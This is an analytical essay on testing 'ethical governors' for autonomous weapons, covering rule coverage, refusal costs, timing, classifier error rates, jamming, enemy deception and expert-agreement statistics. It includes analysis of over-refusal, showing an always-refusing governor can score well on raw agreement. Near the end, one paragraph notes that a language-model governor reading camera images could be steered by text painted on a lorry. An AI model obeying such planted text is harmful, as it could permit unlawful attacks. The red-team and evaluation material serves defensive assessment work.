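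One remedy is a running total. Let H be the deaths expected from earlier strikes in a linked series, h those expected from the next strike and L the limit for the series. The governor permits the next strike only if H + h ≤ L. With L = 6, it permits three strikes and blocks the fourth. But stopping partway can produce the worst result. If the enemy needs only two lorries to keep its post supplied, six civilians will have died for almost no military benefit. The governor therefore has to assess the whole plan before the first strike and use the running total to check that events follow the plan.

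Somebody must also decide which strikes belong to the same series, and several aircraft attacking the same column would need to share their totals. The ethical adaptor does not keep these totals, because its automatic check ignores deaths that the estimator predicted. Counting deaths would still miss some harmful sequences, such as a drone destroying three empty bridges without hurting anyone but leaving a town with no road to its hospital.

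An assessor can test for the problem by giving the governor complete missions as well as single attacks. The lawyers should judge each mission as a whole, without seeing the verdicts on its parts.

### Words without a fixed list of uses

Critics of encoded law argue that rule coverage is impossible for terms such as "excessive", because nobody can list in advance everything they apply to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this "open texture". The proportionality rule is highly open-textured, and the prototype's table of military necessity and collateral damage replaces "excessive" with a few fixed bands.

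A governor can leave the term partly undefined. Suppose that for one type of target, every lawyer on a panel accepts an attack expected to kill up to two civilians and rejects one expected to kill more than eight, but they disagree about the numbers in between. The governor can permit attacks in the first group, refuse those in the second and refer the rest to an operator, holding fire if the operator doesn't answer. It still has full verdict coverage, and the assessor can report the share of cases it refers. If that share is half, people are making most of the difficult decisions about proportionality.

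This answers only part of the objection, since the two limits also depend on circumstances. Two deaths may be excessive if the enemy has already abandoned the target. The panel's numbers are reliable only for the circumstances it considered, so the lawyers have to state those circumstances and the software has to check for them.

### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Fact coverage faces a deeper objection. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement. They reject the view that the true moral theory could be a set of universal rules that a person without moral education could apply competently in any situation. If no such rules exist, programmers cannot encode a complete set.

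The duty to warn civilians shows why someone might accept this. Giving a warning before an attack usually counts in the attack's favour, but it may count against the attack if the enemy will respond by forcing families onto the roof. Whoever encodes the duty can add an exception for this case, but that exception needs its own exception if the families have a safe way out that the enemy does not know about. Purves and his co-authors argue that people handle such cases through abilities that robots cannot have. The abilities they suggest include adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit one another, perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, and moral experience with its own felt quality. They separately object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if all its verdicts are correct.

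A governor can refuse an unusual case only if it can detect that the case is unusual. If the software cannot represent the families on the roof, it will process the attack as routine instead of refusing it. This weakens the defence that a governor does not have to reproduce moral judgement because it enforces agreed rules in a narrow mission and refuses everything else.

Another reply is to train a program on expert verdicts, which may avoid the need to write the rules by hand. But an assessor would then have no list of facts and constraints to inspect. Purves and his co-authors would add that matching verdicts is different from exercising the judgement behind them.

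The coverage procedure can narrow this dispute for a particular mission. After each batch of new cases, the assessor adds the missing facts, then counts how often the next batch contains two cases that the software encodes identically but lawyers decide differently. If adding facts doesn't lower the count, the objection matters in practice. If the count falls almost to zero for attacks on warships in the open sea, moral judgement might still be impossible to codify in general without that causing many errors in such attacks. The assessor would have to repeat the test before anyone used the governor off a coast with fishing boats.

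### What refusing can cost

Refusal by default is based on the assumption that wrongly holding fire is safer than wrongly firing. Suppose a governed drone guards a checkpoint where 20 civilians are waiting, and a lorry drives towards them at speed. The drone's orders mention tanks and convoys but not single lorries, so the governor refuses to fire. If the lorry contains a bomb, the people at the checkpoint may die.

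A calculation of consequences would favour firing even at low certainty. Suppose the lorry contains a bomb with probability p, and three innocent people are inside if it does not. Firing saves 20 lives with probability p and takes three with probability 1 − p, so it reduces expected innocent deaths when 20p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/23 (about 13%). A governor with a certainty threshold of 0.8 would still hold fire when p is between about 13% and 80%, even if its orders covered the lorry.

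The law does not use this calculation. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the people in the lorry do not lose that protection because others are at risk. There is also a practical argument for the default, because a commander can often respond to a refusal by other means. That argument is weak when only the drone can act in time, which is also when designers have the most reason to make it autonomous.

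An assessor should therefore record the likely consequence of each refusal that a missing rule causes. The same kind of gap in the constraints can let an empty lorry escape or leave a crowd undefended, but the second is much more urgent to fix. The designers can then add a narrow order for defending the checkpoint and keep refusal as the default for everything else.

### Ethics beyond the law

A governor that covered every rule in the laws of war could still permit acts that many soldiers would think wrong. In their DARPA-funded paper, Arkin and colleagues accept that the law does not address every ethical concern, and discuss four concerns that go beyond it.

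| Concern | What it adds to the law | Facts a governor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Honour | Choose a more honourable way to fight, or abandon a lawful attack that would disgrace the force | How soldiers and others would regard the attack |
| Hearts and minds | Avoid killing or destruction that would create new enemies or harm civilians after the war | Long-term political and economic effects |
| The soldier's dilemma | Look for an alternative when every choice is bad, as when child soldiers open fire | The fighters' ages and the available alternatives |
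| Double intention | Deliberately reduce civilian deaths as far as possible and accept the costs of doing so | Other weapons, positions and times of attack |

The prototype handles only part of the last concern, by searching for a less harmful release position. Attacking a funeral might well offend a soldier's sense of honour, but the prototype spared the mourners because they were in a cemetery. In the example of child soldiers, Arkin and colleagues base the legality of shooting on the soldier's right of self-defence. An uncrewed drone that is protecting nobody has less reason to shoot.

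Commanders can add some of these concerns to the rules of engagement, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone who appears to be a child unless that person is about to kill someone. Honour and long-term political effects are harder to turn into conditions that sensors can check. Pacifists, as the paper acknowledges, may hold that all warfare is unethical, so no set of constraints that allows attacks could satisfy them.

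Arkin and colleagues propose a readiness score that reports law and wider ethics separately. For each of the US Department of Defense's five principles for responsible AI, a weapon receives a number for legal compliance. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means the minimum compliance a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record additional ethical abilities: A for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about the justice of going to war, and D for help with difficult choices. None of the example letters covers hearts and minds. The paper also leaves unclear what a percentage improvement on legality would measure, since an attack that is already lawful cannot become more lawful in any ordinary sense.

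### ASIMOV and the difficulty of scenarios

The paper takes its aim from a DARPA research programme whose solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, appeared in January 2024. The programme is meant to produce benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it. According to DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, contractors must build software that generates increasingly difficult variations of a scenario. The programme does not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them, and a group on ethical, legal and societal implications advises the contractors.

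In December 2024, DARPA (2024) reported that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. One went to a team led by Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another, worth $8 million, went to the company CoVar (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, 2024). In January 2025, ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reported a multiyear contract to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales.

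Arkin and colleagues describe a method that combines three scores. *Ethical difficulty* measures the scenario, and *ethical capability* measures the weapon's specifications, including its design and test records. Evaluators set both before a simulation starts. *Ethical activity* depends on what the weapon does in each simulated variant. The software records data on how the weapon senses targets, reasons about the context and decides whether to attack. The paper mentions several techniques for scoring difficulty but gives no formula or results.

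A difficulty scale would improve a coverage report, because ten missing rules in routine scenarios are more alarming than ten in rare and contested ones. It would not establish fact coverage, because the generator starts from a mission description that lists key events and sources of variation. If the description omits cargo, the generator can produce thousands of convoys near hospitals without one that carries wounded soldiers. The programme's values also include adherence to the commander's intent. An assessor should score this separately, since a weapon could score highly for following an order it should refuse.

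DARPA's programme page lists aims but no finished benchmark, results or completion date, so it does not show how far the work had progressed by October 2026. Assessors who need a difficulty scale now can make a rough one from the answers they already collect for the coverage test. If ten lawyers judge a case independently, a unanimous answer suggests the case is easy and a five-to-five split suggests it is hard. A case that is easy for lawyers can still be hard for a machine if the decisive fact is difficult to detect.

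## Testing practicality

To test practicality, an assessor can time how long the governor takes to reach a verdict. The quality of the governor's information is harder to test because it depends on sensors, radio links, the commander's staff and the enemy, none of which the programmer controls. The Georgia Tech demonstrations tested very little of this because they ran in a simulator and supplied the governor with confident identifications and fixed orders.

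### Time to a verdict

Every engagement has a deadline. Suppose a lorry drives at a checkpoint at 20 metres per second, and a drone detects it 400 metres away. The lorry will arrive in 20 seconds. In that time the sensors have to classify it, the governor has to apply its rules and find a release position, and the missile has to reach the target:

t_sense + t_rules + t_search + t_flight ≤ 20 s

If classification takes five seconds and the missile's flight takes eight, the governor has seven seconds.

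The search for a release position will probably take most of the available time. A computer can evaluate 40 short formulas in well under a millisecond. But if the estimator tries a position every 10 metres across a square two kilometres wide, it must check about 40,000 positions for each weapon. At 0.1 milliseconds each, one weapon takes four seconds and two take eight, so the governor misses the deadline whenever it rejects the first weapon. A coarser grid is faster, but it may skip the only position that avoids damaging a building.

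The governor's verdict can also become outdated while the missile is in flight. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 12 metres, or about 40 feet, in that time, which is twice the radius for civilian casualties in the prototype's invented data for the Hellfire. A person who was safe when the governor gave its verdict may therefore be in danger when the missile lands, unless the governor predicts where people will move or the missile can still turn away.

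Musandu (2014) objects that a governor is a bottleneck in a fight where speed matters. Arkin intended this bottleneck to force a second opinion before the weapon fires. Musandu proposes a weapon that stays locked until the target's characteristics and the rules together produce a key that activates it. That design has to check much the same facts before firing, so it is not obviously faster.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* reports times measured in tests of its enforcement system, SLEEC@run.time. In the test scenario, a care robot guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. The researchers gave the system nine rules and 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions.

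| What the researchers timed | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the rules | 1.68 ms | 64 ms |
| All the enforcer's work, including the rules | 43.6 ms | 297 ms |
| From a simulated condition to an instruction reaching the robot | 76.1 ms | 104 ms |

The longest time for the enforcer exceeds the longest time for the whole trip because the last row counts only runs that produced an instruction, and the enforcer often runs without producing one. The researchers also built 110 artificial rule sets to test how the system would cope with more rules. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses about quadrupled it.

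A tenth of a second would be fast enough for the lorry, but that time excludes most of what a weapon has to do. A test program supplied the conditions, so the care robot spent no time working out what was in front of it, and unlike a weapon, it had no release positions to search. The enforcer ran on a workstation and sent its instructions over a local WiFi network. A drone would have to carry that computer or rely on a link that the enemy can jam.

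SLEEC@run.time also depends on being able to correct mistakes. Its design allows the robot to briefly enter an "ethics-critical" state before the rules bring it back. A robot that has left a door open can close it, but an autonomous weapon cannot undo a shot. The system produced the expected instruction in all 750 cases, but the researchers derived those expected answers from the same rules, so the result confirms only that the code follows the rules. That is a much easier test to pass than whether a nurse would agree with the instructions.

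Someone who borrowed the rule format for a weapon could also misjudge what a rule does. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions, and the program checks a later exception only if the earlier ones apply. For example, a rule might read, "If the target is an enemy convoy, attack, unless it is near a landmark, in which case hold fire, unless an ambulance is travelling with it, in which case hold fire and report." In the open desert there is no landmark nearby, so the program attacks without checking for an ambulance. The researchers chose this order for the care robot so that it would encourage a tired patient before it suspended the session. A weapon's governor instead needs an independent prohibition for each protected group.

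### What a certainty score is worth

Arkin's design compares the certainty λ of each identification with a threshold τ, but it does not specify how the perception system calculates λ. The number may measure how closely a man resembles the combatants in the training images, or it may estimate the probability that he is a combatant, given his appearance and how many combatants are in the area. A resemblance score can be high even in a place where almost everyone is a civilian.

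Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants. A classifier has a sensitivity of 95% (it flags 95% of combatants) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of civilians unflagged). On average, it flags 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 combatants and 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 civilians. So about half the people it flags are civilians, even though it is 95% accurate.

In general, if b is the share of combatants in the population, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), the share of flagged people who are combatants is

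sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same classifier gives very different results in different places.

| Combatants in the population | Flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

A developer who tests the classifier on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians will find that 95% of the people it flags are soldiers. That figure does not apply to the town. This mismatch is one reason to restrict such weapons to places where nearly everyone is a combatant, as Arkin proposed by limiting them to high-intensity war between states.

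A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more combatants. The second and third rows use invented rates to show the trade-off in the same town.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Stricter | 70% | 99.5% | 35 | 4.75 | 15 |
| Strictest | 40% | 99.9% | 20 | 0.95 | 30 |

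Replacing the original threshold with the stricter one removes about 43 civilians and 12.5 combatants from the list. The next step removes about four more civilians and another 15 combatants. A commander may reasonably find the first trade-off better than the second, though a lawyer may still insist on the second change. At the strictest setting, about one flagged person in 20 is a civilian, and the weapon does not flag most enemy combatants.

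Raising the threshold τ helps only if civilians tend to score lower than combatants. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his herd may look exactly like a fighter. If the classifier gives both a score λ of 0.99, any threshold that excludes the farmer also excludes the fighter. Even when λ is a true probability, a threshold of 0.8 allows up to one in five of the people who pass it to be civilians. Whoever sets τ is therefore deciding how many mistakes to accept, and an assessor should ask who set it and what error rate they intended to accept.

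An assessor should also ask for both error rates, measured with the weapon's own sensors at the ranges, in the weather and among the people it will encounter. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a developer must test the system on about 3,000 civilians without a false alarm. These must be different civilians in different scenes, because 3,000 frames of the same man provide little more evidence than one.

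### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, has long argued that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. If he is right, no threshold will help. He argues that sensors can detect a person but not the person's legal status, and that the law gives programmers no definition of a civilian to encode, since the First Additional Protocol defines civilians as people who are not combatants. He adds that even a machine with excellent sensors would lack the understanding of a situation that soldiers use when someone's intentions are unclear.

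Musandu rejects this objection because many machine-learning methods exist. This reply is weak, because a method can exist without being accurate. He himself mentions a system that recognised objects with 15.8% accuracy across 20,000 categories, and he judged it not good enough for war. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2014, which is a reason to expect further progress. But a rifle is harder to recognise through smoke than in a clear photograph, and recognising it does not show why someone is carrying it.

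In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin accepts that much of the objection holds today. He lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", but argues that machines will eventually do this better than people. He expects them to use through-wall radar and acoustic and seismic sensors, and to combine the results with intelligence reports faster than a person could.

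His argument holds if the sensors make independent errors. Suppose two sensors each have the 95% rates from the town, and the weapon flags a person only if both agree. They would flag about 45 combatants and 2.4 civilians, so civilians would make up one in 20 of the people flagged, down from half with one sensor. If the same thing misleads both sensors, the second adds nothing. For example, a camera and a radar may both correctly detect the farmer's rifle, and the governor will then draw the same wrong conclusion about the farmer from each.

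Arkin also relies on the robot being free to hold fire when an identification is uncertain. This reduces the harm from uncertain identifications but not from confident mistakes, so it does not protect the farmer with a λ of 0.99.

Arkin supports his comparison of robots with soldiers by citing a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures support his claim that people under stress behave badly, but they do not help to judge a classifier. The survey counted needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people. It did not measure how often soldiers mistook a civilian for a fighter, so it cannot show whether a machine would make that mistake less often.

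Hit rates from the drone war in Ukraine cannot show whether software can tell military targets from civilian ones. Both sides have used drones whose software keeps the aircraft on its target after jamming cuts the radio link, but an operator has typically already chosen that target. A hit then shows that the software followed the right vehicle, not that it could have told an army car from a family's car, or a soldier from a man in a camouflage jacket.

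Field results from 2025 or 2026 can't be taken as proof of Arkin's forecast without details of how many civilians were in view, how many of them the software flagged, and how investigators established who the dead were. Without this information, both Arkin's forecast and Sharkey's claim that machines cannot do what Arkin predicts remain untested. The objection is strongest against a governor that has to judge people in a town, and much weaker against one that engages only warships or enemy radars. Those targets have distinctive shapes and signals and rarely resemble civilians, although civilians may still be nearby.

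### Missions that a commander can read

The perception problem is much smaller in a setting with few civilians. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School chose such a setting in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, where they designed ethics checks for unmanned submarines and other craft. Charts show most structures on the seabed, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate, so an unmanned submarine meets few civilians it could accidentally harm.

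The software has three layers modelled on the crew of a submarine. The lowest layer steers, like the sailors at the controls. The middle layer carries out tasks such as searching an area and keeps a picture of the surroundings, like the officers on watch. The top layer, like the captain, decides only which goal to pursue next, based on whether the last one succeeded or failed, and uses no coordinates or sensor readings.

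Commanders write the mission as a short list of goals in plain language. In the main example, the vehicle searches Area A, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches Area B, meets another vehicle in Area C and returns. Each goal has one instruction for success and another for failure. If the vehicle cannot get the sample, it goes straight to the recovery position. A program can execute the same list, so an officer does not have to trust a programmer's translation of the orders.

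The officer can also test every possible course of the mission before the vehicle sails. The program announces each goal, and the officer plays the part of the vehicle by answering whether it succeeded. The example has only 18 possible sequences, so one person could test them all in an afternoon. Longer missions can have far more. Ten successive goals with two outcomes each can produce up to 1,024 sequences, and a third outcome raises the limit to 59,049. That is too many for the officer to read, though a computer can still run them. Brutzman and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing works only if the mission has no loops and is reasonably simple.

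The program asks a yes-or-no ethics question before each goal, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area, and keeps checking it while the vehicle carries out the task. If the answer is no, the program treats the task as failed and follows the branch for failure. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, which describes the later work, separates failed ethics checks from other failures by giving each goal three outcomes: success, failure and exception. This is an improvement for an assessor, who needs to respond differently when a vehicle finds nothing than when it was not allowed to look.

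A discrepancy in the published example shows why readable orders are useful. One constraint sends the vehicle to Goal 4 if it cannot ethically search Area A. In the original list Goal 4 is the meeting in Area C, but in the printed test the program goes to Area B, which is Goal 3. The goals may just have been renumbered, but an officer could spot the discrepancy by comparing the orders with the test, without reading any code.

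Brutzman and colleagues require every ethics question to have an answer that a supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors can determine. This rule excludes some of the most important questions. A navigation system can determine whether the vehicle is outside the protected area, but no sensor can determine whether civilian deaths would be excessive. Mission designers have to replace that question with a measurable one or have the vehicle refer it to a person. The method therefore makes a mission's logic easy to check, but the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers still depends on the same sensors that Sharkey distrusts.

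The later work includes example missions for finding a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat and defending a merchant ship against pirates. Software can search these missions for faults such as a goal that leads back to itself. Checking that a mission contains all the ethical constraints it needs is still future work.

### When the link fails

The school's submarines are not meant to settle hard cases alone. If an enemy submarine escapes into a marine preserve that the vehicle may not enter, the vehicle either gives up and returns to base or asks its commander what to do. Operating under water keeps the vehicles away from most civilians, but it also makes commanders hard to reach because radio barely penetrates the sea. A vehicle may therefore have to abandon the chase long before anyone can reply.

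A governor that refers doubtful cases to an operator may get no answer wherever the enemy can jam its link. If it refers 30% of cases, refuses when it gets no answer, and has a working link half the time, it will refuse 15% of all cases because nobody can answer. An assessor should cut the link at different moments and check what the governor does.

| When the link fails | What the assessor should find |
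|---|---|
| Before the operator answers a referral | The governor holds fire when the waiting time ends |
| After the operator approves, before the weapon fires | The approval expires after a set time, and a change in the scene cancels it |
| While the commander is sending new orders | The governor applies the complete old orders or the complete new ones, never a mixture |
| After a missile has left the aircraft | The missile can turn away by itself, or the planners have allowed for the fact that it can't |

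Expiry matters because the prototype applies its rules only while the aircraft has authority to use lethal force, and someone has to be able to withdraw that authority. Suppose a ceasefire begins five minutes after a drone loses contact. If the authority has no time limit, the drone could still attack an hour later. If the authority expires ten minutes after the last message, the drone can fire for at most five minutes into the ceasefire, though a missile already in the air may land later.

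If a drone may attack for only a short time after losing contact, the enemy can disarm it with ten minutes of jamming. A longer limit keeps the drone useful but gives it more time to act on outdated orders. A commander might accept an hour for a drone over the open sea and two minutes for one above a town. The assessor should record the limit and test the weapon with jamming that outlasts it.

### Orders that change

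Staff can replace the mission orders in Arkin's design, and SLEEC@run.time accepts new rules even while the robot is working. Loading the file is quick, but somebody first has to turn the commander's words into formulas, check them for conflicts with the existing rules and get a lawyer to approve the result. If this takes six hours, the governor keeps applying the old orders for six hours after the commander changes them.

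To measure the delay, the assessor can give the staff a realistic rule change, such as "no strikes within 500 metres of the river crossing until the evacuation ends", and time how long they take to get every weapon to apply it. A ban may take minutes if it uses facts the software already represents, but one that refers to evacuees may be impossible to encode before the evacuation is over. The staff then need a crude substitute, such as closing the whole kill zone, and should practise using it.

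Drones may also receive a rule change at different times. If one drone has the new ban and another does not, they will give different verdicts on the same crossing, and each verdict will be correct under the rules that drone has. The log should record the rule version with every verdict. A weapon that has missed an update should hold fire as soon as it detects that a newer version exists.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* specifies that a robot should change its behaviour only from a stable state, in which it can be safely interrupted. A care robot reaches such a state between exercises, but a weapon may not reach one between release and impact, so the record of rule conflicts has to include a resolution for such cases before the weapon is released.

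### Deception by the enemy

A classifier's error rates are measured on the cases in its test set. An enemy looks for cases in which the classifier fails and produces more of them, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may rise to nearly 100% once the enemy finds a trick that works. The same trick works on every weapon with the same software until the developer finds a fix.

The enemy may try to make the governor block an attack, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. This is always a misuse of the emblem, and it is a war crime if the enemy uses the emblem to invite an attacker's trust and then kill him, but it is easy to do. A governor that protects every marked vehicle will let the lorry pass. The designers may decide to accept this, because a governor that ignored the emblem would endanger real ambulances.

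A more dangerous trick makes the governor permit an attack it should block. Musandu calls this an "induced attack" and says that designers must anticipate such attacks. Suppose the enemy uses false satellite-navigation signals to shift a drone's estimated position by three kilometres. The evidence generator may then wrongly place a village inside a kill zone. The governor would apply its rules correctly but permit an unauthorised attack on the village. The drone could detect the error by comparing its satellite position with the terrain below, and hold fire if they don't match.

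Two of the Naval Postgraduate School's example missions involve a hospital ship and an electronic decoy. If a decoy beside a hospital ship transmitted the radar signal of an enemy warship, a governor that identifies targets by their signals alone might confidently classify the hospital ship as a warship. A governor that also requires a matching shape and checks the reported positions of protected ships might detect the deception.

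To test this, the assessor can give a separate team the weapon's specifications and a modest budget, then ask it to try to make the governor refuse a lawful attack and permit an unlawful one. The report should state how often the team succeeded at each and how much it spent, because a trick is more worrying if it needs only cheap materials, such as paint, rather than a laboratory.

### Use so far, and language models

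None of the work described above identifies a fielded weapon that contains an ethical governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the Department of Defense kept talking to him after the project and might want more research, which suggests interest but does not show that it adopted the governor. The Naval Postgraduate School presents its missions mainly through simulation. It is hard to tell whether such a weapon exists, because armed forces seldom publish the software of their weapons and a system with the same function might have another name.

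Many fielded weapons have simpler limits. A ship's gun may have sectors it cannot fire into, and a drone that hunts radars attacks only those whose signals are in its library. A manufacturer might call such a limit a governor, but a firing sector meets only part of the definition, because it blocks shots without checking them against encoded laws and orders.

The idea has spread more readily to machines that do not kill. In the interview published by Robohub, Arkin said that his group had developed an "intervening ethical governor" for health care. Success there would be weak evidence that a governor could handle target identification or jamming, for the same reasons that the care robot's timings are weak evidence about a weapon.

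Language models have so far had supporting roles in these projects. In 2020 a developer connected the Naval Postgraduate School's pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The game produced interesting and "occasionally outlandish" situations for the mission. The SLEEC researchers cite another group that uses language models to help people draft and check rules before a robot starts work. Neither project tested a language model as a governor, because the model did not permit or block a robot's actions.

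A language model proposed for that role should undergo the same tests, and some will be harder to pass. Its response time varies with the length of its answer, so the assessor needs to measure the slowest response as well as the average. A model that reads camera images may also treat writing in the scene as an instruction, which would let an enemy manipulate the governor by painting text on a lorry. A more cautious design would use the language model only to describe the scene and leave the verdict to fixed rules. Those rules would be as easy to inspect as Arkin's, but a false description would give them wrong information, just as a mistaken classifier does.

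## Testing agreement with expert judgement

An assessor tests agreement by giving the same cases to the governor and to qualified people, then comparing their verdicts. There is no standard method for doing this. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveyed ethical software in several fields and listed objective validation among the unresolved problems. Many developers test a program on an ethical dilemma and count it as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. For a weapon, people who did not build it should decide which resolution is right.

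### Collecting the judgements

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Record the version of the governor's software and rules, and change nothing until the test ends.
2. Recruit separate panels of military lawyers, commanders and ethicists. Leave out anyone who helped to build the governor or encode its rules.
3. Write cases that include attacks the experts will probably permit as well as attacks they will probably refuse. Describe the military advantage in concrete terms.
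4. Have each expert judge the cases alone, in random order, without seeing the governor's verdicts. Ask for a verdict and the reason for it.
5. Repeat some cases a few weeks later with the place names changed, to find out how often experts contradict themselves.
6. Measure how often the experts agree with one another.
7. Run the cases through the governor and compare its verdicts with those of each panel.

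The panels answer different questions. Lawyers can judge whether an attack is lawful, commanders can judge how much it would help the mission, and ethicists can judge whether a lawful attack, such as bombing a funeral in an open field, would still be wrong. If a lawyer permits that attack and an ethicist refuses it, each may be right about their own question, so an assessor should not pool their answers.

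The information the experts receive also affects the result. Suppose the drone's software reports a convoy with no civilians nearby, but the video shows a school bus behind the last lorry. Experts who read only the report would probably permit the attack, as the governor does, but experts who watch the video would refuse it. Comparing the governor with experts who have the same data tests its rules, while comparing it with experts who know the true scene tests the whole weapon. An assessor needs both comparisons, because better rules would not help the software detect the bus.

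Some test cases should be easy. An article on the website Just Security repeats an example from military manuals, in which an air attack on a lone fuel tanker in the heart of a crowded city would be excessive. A governor that permits this attack has a serious fault, however well it does on other cases.

### The governor that always refuses

Suppose the experts refuse 90 of 100 attacks and permit 10. A governor that refuses every attack agrees with them in 90% of cases. It also passes the tests of consistency, completeness and practicality, so only the agreement test can exclude it. But its raw agreement rate is too high to rule it out.

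Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if the two judges each refused as often as before but chose which cases to refuse at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the governor that always refuses, p_e = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9. Since p_o is also 0.9, kappa is 0.

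Kappa can mislead too, because it treats both kinds of error alike. The table adds two invented governors that judge the same 100 cases.

| Governor | Attacks it refuses, of the 90 the experts refuse | Attacks it permits, of the 10 the experts permit | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Cautious | 90 | 4 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Permissive | 84 | 8 | 92% | 0.62 |

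The permissive governor has the highest kappa, but it permits six attacks that the experts would refuse. The cautious governor permits none of those but refuses six attacks that the experts would allow. An assessor should report the two error rates separately, because wrongly permitting an attack may kill civilians, while wrongly refusing one often leaves the commander with other options.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the permissive governor kept the same two error rates on a set with 50 attacks of each kind, its kappa would rise from 0.62 to 0.73, so the report has to state the mix. A balanced set also gives a better estimate of how often the governor wrongly refuses, because with only 10 permitted attacks a single verdict changes that rate by ten percentage points. The cautious governor wrongly permitted no attacks in 90 cases, but if those cases were a random sample, its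 true rate of wrongly permitted attacks could still be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence.

Disagreement among experts limits how high a governor can score. Suppose 70% of military lawyers would permit a certain attack and 30% would refuse it. A governor that permits the attack agrees with a randomly picked lawyer 70% of the time, which is the highest possible score on that case. Two randomly picked lawyers agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). On cases where all the lawyers agree, 70% would be a poor score because the maximum is 100%. An assessor should therefore calculate the highest possible score for the chosen cases and report it beside the governor's own.

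### Principles learned from ethicists

Michael and Susan Anderson used expert agreement to build their programs as well as to test them. Their website, Machine Ethics, divides the method into four steps: find cases on which experts agree, identify the duties involved, derive a principle that balances those duties, and build it into a system. MedEthEx (2006) applied the method to patients who refuse treatment. It learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or lose a large benefit. Nallur describes the program as a proof of concept that nobody tested with users in a real setting.

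A later program, GenEth, can learn a principle for any field. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) explains it using the example of a car that can take control from its driver.

1. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions and marks the better one, as determined by a consensus of ethicists.
2. The ethicist scores each action on the features that matter, such as respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people.
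3. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.
4. It searches for a principle that is true of all these differences and false of all of them when the two actions change places.

In one case, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 points higher than taking over on autonomy and 2 higher on preventing harm, but 2 lower on obeying the speed limit. In another, a driver is far above the limit for no apparent reason. Taking over scores 2 points lower than leaving the driver in control on autonomy but 4 higher on obeying the speed limit, and the two options score the same on preventing harm.

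GenEth used six such cases to learn a principle with five alternative conditions. One condition favours an action that does at least 1 point better on the speed limit and no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm. The car therefore takes over from the reckless driver but lets the other driver continue to the hospital.

GenEth also detects when ethicists have decided two cases differently even though the cases have identical scores. The ethicists then have to add a missing feature or use a finer scale. The coverage test for a governor uses the same check to find missing facts.

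The Andersons tested the learned principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One ethicist matched it on all 28 questions, two on 25, one on 24 and one on 21. On every question, most of the five agreed with the program.

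Those figures overstate what the program could do with unfamiliar cases. The ethicist with the perfect score worked on the project, and without that person agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The program had also already learned from 17 of the 28 questions. The four outside ethicists therefore gave only 44 answers, on the 11 new questions, that test whether the principles extend to new cases.

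The Andersons expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features stand out. This could remove misunderstandings, but it also points the ethicists to the features that the program uses. A test should also show whether experts would pick out those features for themselves.

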